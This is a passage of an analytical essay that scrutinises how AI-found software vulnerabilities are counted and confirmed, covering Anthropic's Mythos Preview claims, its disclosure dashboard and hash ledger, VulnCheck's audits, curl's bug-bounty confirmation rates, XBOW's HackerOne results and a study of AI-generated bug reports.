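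High agreement can also arise by chance when most reports get the same rating. If the model and the contractors each independently rated 90% of the reports as high and 10% as critical, they would still agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The post doesn't give the distribution of ratings, so readers can't judge how meaningful the 89% agreement is.

The reviewed reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic sends the contractors the most severe bugs first. Carlini and colleagues say they can't be certain of the severities. They write that if the results hold for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. Much of the coverage left out this condition.

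A larger review soon found lower agreement on severity. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports on 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Security firms, or in some cases Anthropic, reviewed these findings and judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. If the 89% agreement on severity had held for this group, at least 89% would have kept a high or critical rating.

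The April claim of thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities still appears fairly sound. The model had given 6,202 open-source findings one of those ratings by then, and if the unreviewed ones resemble the reviewed ones, about 3,870 deserve it. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known this in April, and the review Anthropic cited as support greatly overstated how well the ratings would hold up. Anthropic has since moved such figures to a public dashboard.

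### The embargo as a defence

Anthropic's main defence for omitting details is the embargo on unpatched bugs. In place of the details, Carlini and colleagues printed more than a dozen hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Any change to a document produces a different code. Anthropic promises to publish the document behind each hash once the disclosure process ends, at most 135 days after it reports the flaw. Readers can then confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April.

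Publishing hashes also exposes failures, because anyone can see if Anthropic never reveals the document behind one. Until Anthropic reveals a document, its hash proves only that the document exists, and the finding it describes may turn out to be a mistake. And Anthropic chose which findings to hash, so the hashes can't show what the thousands of others are like.

The embargo doesn't explain why the rate of false alarms is missing, which was Schneier and Lie's complaint. Anthropic's checks are a better answer. Contractors review the findings, and AddressSanitizer, which is used to check memory errors, let no false positives through in the FFmpeg search. But Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equally reliable test for logic bugs, where a program runs as written but the code has the wrong rule for, say, who may log in. They found many logic bugs too, and they don't break down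 the thousands of vulnerabilities by type.

The later figure of 90.6% only partly answers Schneier and Lie, who had asked about the model's unfiltered output. It covers only candidates that the model had rated as serious, after a final agent had removed reports it classed as false or trivial. The rate for the unfiltered output remains unknown. Schneier and Lie's essay at Schneier on Security also misstated the result of the review, saying that the contractors had agreed with the model 198 times, when 198 was the number of reports reviewed.

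They also object to the choice of targets. They expect such models to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices or industrial control systems. If so, a success rate measured on Firefox would be too optimistic for hospital equipment. Anthropic's reasoning suggests instead that neglected software would yield more bugs. Carlini and colleagues chose heavily audited programs because other people had already removed nearly all the easy bugs. Both arguments are plausible, and only scans of neglected software could show which is right.

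Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the "thousands" of vulnerabilities rest on 198 manual reviews. This is true of the confirmed severities, but the count itself came from the model's output. The article also describes the 7,000 entry points in the OSS-Fuzz test as 7,000 separate pieces of software, about seven times the real number. It reports that the model failed to exploit anything in the Linux kernel, although Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen successful attacks by users who already had an account on the machine.

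### Ottenheimer's case against the claim

Davi Ottenheimer published the most detailed attack, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on flyingpenguin six days after the launch. He read the model's system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a new model, and found that only seven of its 244 pages dealt with cybersecurity. Those pages did not include a count of new vulnerabilities, a list of CVEs, a false positive rate, the share of finds that were already known, or a comparison with fuzzers. The claim of "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's blog post and its announcement of Project Glasswing.

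The embargo justifies withholding the list of CVEs but not the rates or the comparison, so Ottenheimer is right to criticize those two omissions. However, he goes too far in concluding that the security story was all marketing with "basically no evidence." One of his readers objected to that conclusion, pointing to the 198 reviews.

He is also inconsistent about what counts as confirmation. He dismisses Anthropic's results because the company evaluated itself, but accepts 20 vulnerabilities from Google's AI system Big Sleep as "independently confirmed by the organization that did the work". In both cases the finder checked its own results, which has some value but is not independent confirmation.

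Ottenheimer was right when he complained that no partner had confirmed a specific find, but Mozilla soon answered the complaint. He then objected that Mozilla claimed 271 bugs while its advisory for Firefox 150 credited Anthropic with only three CVEs. Mozilla explains that it groups bugs found by its own staff under a few shared CVEs. In Firefox 150, three shared CVEs covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, a total of 316, including some that staff had found by other means. The three CVEs credited to Anthropic were for separate bugs that it had reported months earlier. Counts of CVEs and bugs for the same release can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred.

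He also suspected that ordinary fuzzers would have caught the same bugs. Mozilla's examples are evidence against this, since fuzzers had missed at least one of them for years, and others were escapes from the browser's protective sandbox, which fuzzers rarely find. But Mozilla selected only a dozen examples from 271 bugs, and nobody has published how many of the rest a fuzzer would have found with the same money and time.

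Ottenheimer also cites an experiment by the security start-up AISLE, in which eight small, freely available models all detected the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's announcement. He concludes that the capability is commonplace. However, AISLE had pointed the models at flaws that Anthropic had already published, so the experiment didn't test an unguided search.

Ottenheimer's best point is about how to read Anthropic's exploit count. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had "developed working exploits 181 times" from Firefox bugs, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Schneier and Lie, among others, took this to mean 181 usable attacks. Ottenheimer found the denominator in the system card. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes discovered by Opus 4.6, and the model made five attempts on each, 250 in all. The 181 are successful attempts, a rate of 72.4%, and almost all of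 them used the same two bugs. Without those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic had also removed the browser's sandbox for the test, and Mozilla had already patched the bugs.

Anthropic ran the second test itself and published the result, which is how Ottenheimer knew about it. The large gap between the two models on the original set is real, because both had the same two bugs available and Opus 4.6 almost never exploited them. But a reader who saw only the blog post could not have known that the 181 exploits relied almost entirely on two bugs.

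## Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard and its outside audits

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic opened a public dashboard that tracks its vulnerability findings from first suspicion to fix. Its most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, but his *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) credits Anthropic as the first organisation to work through such a backlog of findings publicly enough for outsiders to examine it.

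The dashboard covers only the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself, with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. It leaves out the vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing partners found in their own code. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning found 5,500 more by October, so about 96% of the total Anthropic now claims is outside the dashboard. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and CNA doesn't say who verified the vulnerabilities.

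### From candidates to patches

The table gives the counts for all severities on the opening day and on 2 November, with the meaning that Anthropic gives each stage.

| Stage | What Anthropic counts | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | candidates that an outside security firm has checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
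| Confirmed | reviewed candidates that the firm judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | confirmed findings sent to maintainers | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | findings sent without the firms' check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | both kinds of report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | reports that a maintainer has answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | findings that maintainers fixed after the report | 97 | 629 |

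Direct reports, which bypass the outside firms, made up 63% of the total in November, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. In May, Anthropic said it sent findings directly when maintainers asked it to, but by November it described these requests as only one of the reasons. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), a policy last updated in March, had promised that a human researcher would generally have reviewed and confirmed every report.

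In November the firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported to maintainers by that route, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these will be duplicates or already fixed bugs, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report all the real ones. Anthropic initially made 1,596 reports in about 60 days, and in June Garrity estimated that reporting every candidate at that pace would take 2.4 years. The number of unreported candidates has since grown from 21,423 to 32,879, although many may never need to be reported.

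An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer responded, possibly to say that the finding is wrong, so the 3,635 acknowledgements aren't confirmations.

Anthropic also counts 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are similar records on the code-hosting site. Identifiers outnumber patches, partly because maintainers can publish an identifier before they have a fix and partly because identifiers and findings don't match one to one. For example, one FreeBSD finding has two CVEs, while three findings in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP share an advisory. The May count was 88, but it covered only findings with a patch, so part of the increase comes from the change in definition.

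By November Anthropic had reported findings in 680 projects. Like the 281 in May, this figure counts only projects with a report, and Anthropic gives no newer total for projects scanned. The 5,087 reports average 7.5 per project, but that excludes projects where Claude found nothing and projects whose findings have not yet been reported. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May, so the average per scanned project is at most about five.

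### What the 94.2% covers

The firms' 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer won't fix. A small test gives some idea of how much duplicates can affect the rate. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings to participating maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who look for security flaws professionally, assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version. According to Anthropic, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The true positive rate is 99% by the dashboard's definition, or 88% if duplicates don't count as true positives.

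The 94.2% also excludes the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed, and the reviewed ones aren't typical of them. In May, Claude had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical, but about nine in ten of those under review had such a rating. (The 90.8% in the table covers all severities, while the 90.6% in Anthropic's written update covers only the 1,752 assessed findings that Claude had rated high or critical.) Echo, a software supply-chain company, warned that the rate may describe little more than the best candidates, Help Net Security reported.

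With 6,376 reviews, chance alone would move the rate by only about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. Nearly all the uncertainty about the unreviewed candidates comes from how Anthropic chose which ones to send for review. The rise since May is hard to interpret for the same reason. Firms confirmed 4,283 (95.7%) of the 4,476 candidates they reviewed after 22 May. Newer models may be more accurate, Anthropic may be filtering candidates better before sending them out, or it may have sent easier ones.

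Without any assumption about the unreviewed candidates, the share of all candidates that are real has these limits:

$$\frac{6{,}009}{37{,}966} \approx 16\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{37{,}966 - 367}{37{,}966} \approx 99\%$$

The 367 are the candidates that the firms rejected. In May the range was 7.5% to 99.2%, so more than five months of reviewing raised the minimum by about eight points and barely moved the maximum. The November range is 6,009 to 37,599 real findings. Applying the 94.2% to all the candidates would give almost 35,800, close to the top of the range. The minimum for distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities is below 6,009, because that number includes duplicates.

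### The ledger of hashes

Below the counts, Anthropic publishes a ledger, a much longer version of the list of hashes that Carlini and colleagues printed in April. For each entry, Anthropic writes a document that names the project, locates the flaw, describes how to reproduce it, and records its severity ratings so far. The document also contains a hash of the proof of concept. The document's fields are in a fixed order with no spaces between them, so anyone who runs the public algorithm SHA-3-512 on the published document should get the hash listed in the ledger.

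Anthropic therefore can't, for instance, quietly replace an exaggerated severity rating with a modest one. The date is less secure, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and notes that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider needs an old copy of the ledger to confirm when an entry appeared. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, complains that Anthropic had updated the ledger in only two large batches by September, so the "reveal" dates didn't match the days when readers could first see the findings.

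The ledger makes some failures visible, since Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and marks entries that are withdrawn or duplicates. But it includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Candidates that the firms rejected are missing unless Anthropic had already planned to report them. The tens of thousands of candidates still waiting for review are also missing, as are runs that found nothing. The hashes can prove that a finding was on the list, but not that the list is complete. To prove that, Anthropic would have to commit to a list of targets and runs before it knew the results.

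The ledger has also omitted successes. In June, Garrity noticed that it didn't include the FreeBSD flaw, the only one in Anthropic's launch announcement with a CVE. Anthropic has since added it. A larger gap remains, because Anthropic had 4,147 confirmed findings that it hadn't passed on in November, but the ledger had only 193 entries waiting to go out. Even if every duplicate and withdrawn entry had once been a confirmed finding, almost 1,900 of these findings would have no entry, unless Anthropic counts some of them as direct reports.

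### VulnCheck's audits

Garrity began counting in April, before the dashboard existed, when VulnCheck searched all CVE records for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 matches. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools and related software, and 40 credited its researchers or their collaborators. Only one could be tied explicitly to Project Glasswing. He examined the dashboard in June and September, and again in a 9 November audit described by Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

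| | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger: reported, not marked as fixed | – | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Ledger: not yet reported | – | 191 | 193 |
| Ledger: fixed | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Ledger: withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Ledger: duplicate | – | 2 | 1,654 |
| Ledger: all entries | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Dashboard: patched | 97 (22 May) | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and Garrity's posts end with an invitation to book a demonstration. His argument that huge counts of findings are little help in judging a company's risk is also an argument for buying such data. But the ledger is public, so others can repeat his counts, and his categories for September and November add up to the totals. He also tells readers not to dismiss AI tools, which he considers valuable for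 finding vulnerabilities.

By November, 28% of the entries were duplicates or withdrawn. Garrity questions the 94.2% rate because of this, and asks how Anthropic accounts for such findings in it. Part of the answer is in the glossary. A duplicate is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so Claude may have been right both times but found only one bug. A withdrawn entry could be a mistake, a bug that other people already knew about, or a finding whose document Anthropic edited and listed again under a new hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date and can't tell which of these happened, so they can't assume that all 419 withdrawals were false alarms.

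Anthropic's correction suggests that the duplicates were mostly among the reports it sent directly to maintainers. In November it lowered three totals from the previous month: all reports, acknowledged reports and direct reports. It said many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and that it had stopped counting those and some it had withdrawn. The number of reports that had gone through the firms isn't among the three. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. In November the figure was 3,225, a drop of roughly 1,700, which is close to the 1,654 duplicates.

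Most of the duplicates were therefore probably direct reports, which the 94.2% rate has never covered, so they are weak evidence against it. They are better evidence about the direct reports, because maintainers who received the same bug more than once had to find the duplication themselves or wait for Anthropic to notice. The correction would be more useful if Anthropic had shown the old totals next to the new ones.

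Infosecurity Magazine wrongly describes the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, unique vulnerabilities. These entries include the direct reports, which the firms did not check, so the firms can have checked at most about 2,050 of them. Maintainers may have judged some of the others, as the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl has, but the dashboard does not show how many reports maintainers accepted or rejected.

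### Claude's severity ratings

In November, Anthropic had ratings from both Claude and an outside firm for 1,868 findings on the ledger. The two ratings matched in 88.0% of cases and were within one level of each other in 97.9%, almost the same rates as for the 198 reports in April. This time Anthropic published the full table, so readers can calculate that chance alone would have produced agreement on only about 46% of the findings.

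The firms agreed with Claude much less often on the most serious findings. They kept the rating for only 170 of the 302 that Claude rated critical, and lowered 110 of the rest to high. Across the whole table, when a firm and Claude disagreed, the firm's rating was lower three times out of four.

A count of "high or critical" findings doesn't show most of those downgrades. In the November table, the firms rated only 4% of Claude's high or critical findings below high, compared with 31% of those they judged real in the May review. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the table covers only findings on the ledger and Anthropic prioritizes reporting serious bugs. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the table also includes 367 findings that both sides rated medium. Claude may have become better at rating severity, or the firms may lean towards the rating Claude had already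 recorded.

Maintainers disagree with Claude much more often. Garrity found that, among the findings with ratings from both in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have rated at least 44% of Claude's high or critical findings medium or low. Garrity doesn't say how many findings he compared. Maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, so the comparison leaves out most of the ledger.

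Echo's smaller comparison, reported by Help Net Security, covers 27 findings that had CVEs in May. Claude had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers assessed them. Claude had overstated the severity of 13 findings and understated the severity of one. It had rated one flaw critical in Temporal, a program that coordinates work across servers, and described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential.

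Anthropic explains that Claude rates a finding before the maintainer has any input, and that projects have their own severity rules. This fits the Temporal case well. Any total based on Claude's ratings, such as the 6,202 high or critical candidates in May, will therefore look too high to maintainers. Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it will generally defer to maintainers when they disagree about severity.

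Garrity would like Anthropic to publish the inputs to CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities. These inputs record, for example, whether an attacker first needs an account on the system. Outsiders could then see whether Claude tends to get one particular assumption wrong or rates everything too high.

### Fixes

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and that there was "something fishy about the data". Infosecurity Magazine has since misreported several of the figures. It says the 217 fixes in the ledger are less than 0.5% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic claims to have found, but 217 of the 37,966 candidates is 0.57%. It gives the 4,866 reported findings as almost 13% of 5,276, but they are 92% of that number and 13% of all candidates. It also counts 1,668 duplicates among the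 entries added since September, although the whole ledger had only 1,654.

The 0.57% is a poor measure of quality even when the arithmetic is right. Its denominator includes almost 33,000 candidates that Anthropic hasn't reported, so maintainers have had no chance to respond to them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) has the same problem when it compares 126 published CVEs with more than 23,000 findings. Such figures mostly reflect how slowly findings move through review and reporting. The 629 patches on the dashboard are 1.7% of all candidates but 12.4% of the reports that maintainers received.

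Even 12.4% is hard to judge, because many of the reports were recent. A fairer test would follow the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May. The dashboard's totals don't show how many of those reports led to patches, but there were only 629 patches in all. Maintainers had therefore fixed at most 39% of the 1,596 after more than five months, or slightly more if some of the reports later proved to be duplicates.

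The choice between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 also matters. In September, Garrity pointed out that the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and reviewed it too little. Part of the gap probably comes from Anthropic's policy, which is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The ledger seems to show a fix only once Anthropic has disclosed the finding. But by 2 November, all 421 patches from Garrity's September audit were about eight weeks old or more, and the ledger still showed only 217 fixes. At least 204 were therefore missing after the usual wait had ended. The policy allows longer waits, but Anthropic doesn't say on the dashboard whether it used them.

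Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days that it normally gives maintainers. Some maintainers fix bugs without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses a few. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for every report sent in May, so only the last two reasons still applied to those reports.

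Long delays also give other people time to find the same bugs. In September, Garrity counted 18 revealed findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The dashboard doesn't count these as patched, because its definition requires the fix to come after the report.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. By then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported, and the average presumably covers only those 75. The quickest fixes enter the average first, so it will tend to rise as maintainers finish the slower ones.

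## What maintainers and bounty programmes record

Anthropic's dashboard counts the reports that maintainers answered, whatever the answer was. Maintainers know which reports they rejected, and a few publish the numbers. The fullest record comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written for years about the security reports the project receives, including the useless ones.

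### How curl's confirmation rate fell and recovered

In April 2019, curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that runs such "bug bounty" programmes for many organisations. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 reports. The project's security team confirmed 73 of them (about 15%) as vulnerabilities and classed another 92 as ordinary bugs. It dismissed 311 as neither, and one was still open.

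Then people began to send reports written by language models. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that fewer than 5% of reports from 2025 onwards were confirmed as vulnerabilities. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop".

Six years into the programme, Stenberg, posting as bagder, gave new totals of 520 reports and 78 confirmed vulnerabilities. The team had confirmed only 5 of the 43 reports received since the earlier count, or 12%, but this barely changed the overall confirmation rate, which was still 15%.

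When a smaller share of reports is valid, maintainers spend more time per confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If one report in twenty is real, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours per confirmed vulnerability, compared with 10 to 80 at the old rate of 15%. These figures are rough, because the team can dismiss the worst reports within minutes, while a long and plausible one takes much longer to debunk.

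curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and left HackerOne, but returned to the platform in March. From then on, the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem and that the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities. The payments had ended at about the time that AI models were improving, so curl's figures alone can't show which change mattered more. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better models were a large part of it.

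The higher rate didn't reduce the team's work, because the number of reports had doubled. Suppose curl received 100 reports in some period of 2025, of which 5 were real, and 200 in the same period of 2026, of which 32 were real. The team would confirm more than six times as many vulnerabilities but also have to examine 168 reports that were not vulnerabilities, up from 95. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), as quoted by Willison (2026).

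Even the team's verdicts can change. In his email *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026, Stenberg says he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed his mind and called it "just a bug".

### Three AI scans of curl

In May 2026, the curl project received the results of a Mythos Preview scan that someone with access to the model had run for it. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", although only the AI had confirmed them. As Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the five and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives that described shortcomings curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

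That is a confirmation rate of 20%, but with only five findings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%, at 95% confidence. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing", since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl. He acknowledged that those tools had an advantage. They had prompted two to three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone before Mythos Preview started. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same earlier version of the code.

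In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg reported in his email *Daniel's week* of 12 June that this work had produced 22 issues, one of which the curl project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability by then.

The largest batch came in November from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, the service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. It sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 rated low and one medium. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdict. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

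Of the 45 claims, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but the curl maintainers confirmed only 5 (11%) as vulnerabilities. curl had decided to raise its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted a few more of the other 36 in earlier years.

The scanner's most important find in curl came in September and isn't part of the November batch. Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. curl rated the error high severity, a rating it had given to only two other flaws since 2021. A fair assessment of the scanner would count both this find and the 40 claims in the November batch that curl did not accept as vulnerabilities.

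The September flaw may also be evidence of imperfect recall. The Mythos Preview report in May found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, so if the flaw was already in the code then, the scan missed it.

### Why recipients reach such different rates

The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings had confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed by November, compared with curl's 11%. Part of the difference comes from what each party counts as correct. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems' ability to find and fix vulnerabilities, defines correctness as the share of results that the receiving party judges correct, and treats about nine in ten as expert level when no better benchmark exists. curl's November batch would reach that level if the claim were only that each finding was a real problem. But for the task of finding vulnerabilities, *SoK* requires confirmation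 that each finding is a vulnerability, and by that standard the batch falls far short of expert level.

Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on how people use the software. Programs can use curl's functions through a library with hundreds of options. Stenberg complains that AI models now combine these options in "crazy" sequences that do something unexpected but that nobody is likely to use. A tester can reproduce the behaviour and call the finding real even if the maintainer sees no user it could harm.

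Severity also matters when comparing these results. Penetration testers judged 96 of 97 early OSS Scanner findings to be real, but they saw only findings rated high or critical. Nearly all of curl's 45 findings were rated low, close to the line between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug.

*How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL* reports that Anthropic's findings led to eight CVEs in wolfSSL, an encryption library. The company behind the library already spent thousands of dollars a month on testing with other models, none of which had found these flaws. It concluded that Mythos Preview was as good as the hype, at least on its own code. Stenberg, whose full-time work on curl was made possible by wolfSSL, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the model's results on curl.

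wolfSSL's eight CVEs are not a success rate, because the company doesn't say how many findings Anthropic sent. Eight accepted out of eight would be an excellent result, and eight out of eighty would be close to curl's 11%.

The two projects also handle minor flaws differently. In *Why is wolfSSL reporting so many CVEs?*, wolfSSL (2026) expects some "CVE inflation" but says it will keep publishing CVEs promptly, however many there are. The number rose from 8 in one release to 15 and then 22 in later releases. curl has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. If both projects received equally good reports, wolfSSL would probably confirm more of them.

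The rate also depends on how much a finding is checked before it reaches the maintainer. Carlini's team at Anthropic worked directly with wolfSSL, while curl's November batch arrived in an automated email. The maintainer's own tools affect the rate too. wolfSSL says it receives far fewer reports than other projects because it has long run AI scanners on its own code. Such scanning can reduce the number of bugs an outside system finds, even if that system hasn't changed.

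### XBOW's record on HackerOne

The same counts of bounty programme verdicts can produce very different rates. XBOW, a start-up whose AI system looks for flaws in websites and other online services, reached the top of HackerOne's American ranking in June 2025 and published the outcomes of its reports. Of 1,044 reports, 886 had received a verdict. The programmes had fixed 130 of the reported vulnerabilities and accepted another 303 that still needed a fix. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as "informative" and 36 as not applicable. The remaining 158 reports were new or pending.

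| How to treat the doubtful reports | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count duplicates as genuine | 641 of 886 | 72% |
| Count duplicates as failures | 433 of 886 | 49% |
| Leave duplicates out | 433 of 678 | 64% |
| Count duplicates and informative reports as genuine | 850 of 886 | 96% |
| Count only accepted reports, out of all reports sent | 433 of 1,044 | 41% |

The 72% is a reasonable estimate of how often XBOW's claims were true, if the reports it duplicated were valid. A company deciding whether to let XBOW test its website might care more about the 49%, because it would learn nothing new from a duplicate. Both rates cover reports that XBOW's staff reviewed before sending, so neither measures the system's raw output.

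The 158 undecided reports add less uncertainty. The 72% would fall to 61% if the programmes rejected all of them and rise to 77% if they accepted all of them.

"Informative" is the hardest category to interpret. In curl's statistics it meant a bug that wasn't a vulnerability, so counting such reports as complete failures would be too harsh. Since 26 October 2026, curl has also closed HackerOne reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as "informative" and asked the senders to resubmit them on GitHub, where it wants such vulnerabilities reported publicly. Anyone who calculated a success rate from HackerOne's labels alone would now count some real vulnerabilities as failures.

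### Reports without a verdict

Undecided reports matter more in *Copilot or Culprit?*, a study by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) of how AI is changing bug reports in open-source software. They sent maintainers 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, after checking each report against their own reporting rules. The maintainers judged 37 valid and rejected two, and the other 14 had no clear verdict when the paper was written.

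$$\frac{37}{53} = 69.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{37}{37 + 2} = 94.9\%$$

The first rate counts the 14 undecided reports as rejections. The second leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that maintainers will accept them at the same rate as the rest. If maintainers accepted half of the 14, the final rate would be 83%. The highest possible rate is 96%, or 51 of 53. Liu and colleagues give both rates, so readers can work out these limits. "Valid" here means that the maintainer accepted the bug as real, so these rates should be compared with the 91% of reports in curl's November batch that identified a problem, rather than the 11% that were vulnerabilities.

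The choice of denominator can change which group of reports looks better. Liu and colleagues collected 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and used language models and human reviewers to classify them. AI had discovered the bugs in 396 of the reports. Maintainers judged 101 of these valid and 48 invalid, and gave no clear verdict on 247.

| | Valid, of all reports | Valid, of decided reports | No clear verdict |
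|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs discovered by AI | 25.5% | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| Reports with no known AI involvement | 29.2% | 51.3% | 43.0% |

AI-discovered bugs look slightly worse in the first column and much better in the second. Differences between projects and periods explain some of this. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, the AI-discovered ones were about 11 percentage points less likely to be judged valid. Among decided reports, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

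Liu and colleagues compare the 69.8% for their own 53 reports with the 25.5% for AI-discovered bugs in general, a gap of 44 points. The gap is 27 points among reports that maintainers decided on, so much of the advantage came from maintainers answering a larger share of the team's reports. Careful reporting may explain this, but the team may also have chosen bugs or projects where maintainers were more likely to respond.

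Maintainers may close a report without giving a clear verdict. Of 160 AI-discovered reports that maintainers closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments. Counting every closed report as decided would treat reports without a verdict as rejected.

Undecided reports can also exaggerate an improvement. Among decided reports involving AI, the valid share rose by about five percentage points per quarter. Over the same period, the share without a clear verdict grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. The reports may well have improved, but maintainers may also have left more of the difficult ones unanswered.

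### Duplicates

When many people use similar models to search the same code, they tend to find the same bugs. Stenberg noticed in April that curl was getting very detailed duplicate reports, which he took as a sign that AI had written them. He has since described "an army of AI-using researchers" who study each newly announced vulnerability and look for similar mistakes nearby.

Developers of the Linux kernel, among other projects, confirmed to Stenberg that they were seeing the same surge in reports. When OpenAI searched the kernel, 360 of the 948 flaws its agents exploited were already known. If other people had reported those 360 and included them in their own totals, adding OpenAI's 948 to those totals would count the 360 twice.

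Adding up teams' finds counts shared flaws more than once, and the error grows with the number of teams. Suppose five teams each report 100 genuine flaws in the kernel, 40 found by every team and 60 found by no other team. Each team can truthfully announce 100 finds, for a total of 500, but there are only 340 distinct flaws (40 + 5 × 60). The maintainers still have to read all 500 reports to identify the duplicates.

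Whether a report is marked as a duplicate also depends as much on its timing as on its quality. If two teams find the same flaw in the same week, the programme credits the first report and marks the second as a duplicate. When curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest, Stenberg expected a higher share of duplicates once it reopened. A team that saved its reports for August could therefore have a lower success rate than one that had sent the same reports in June.

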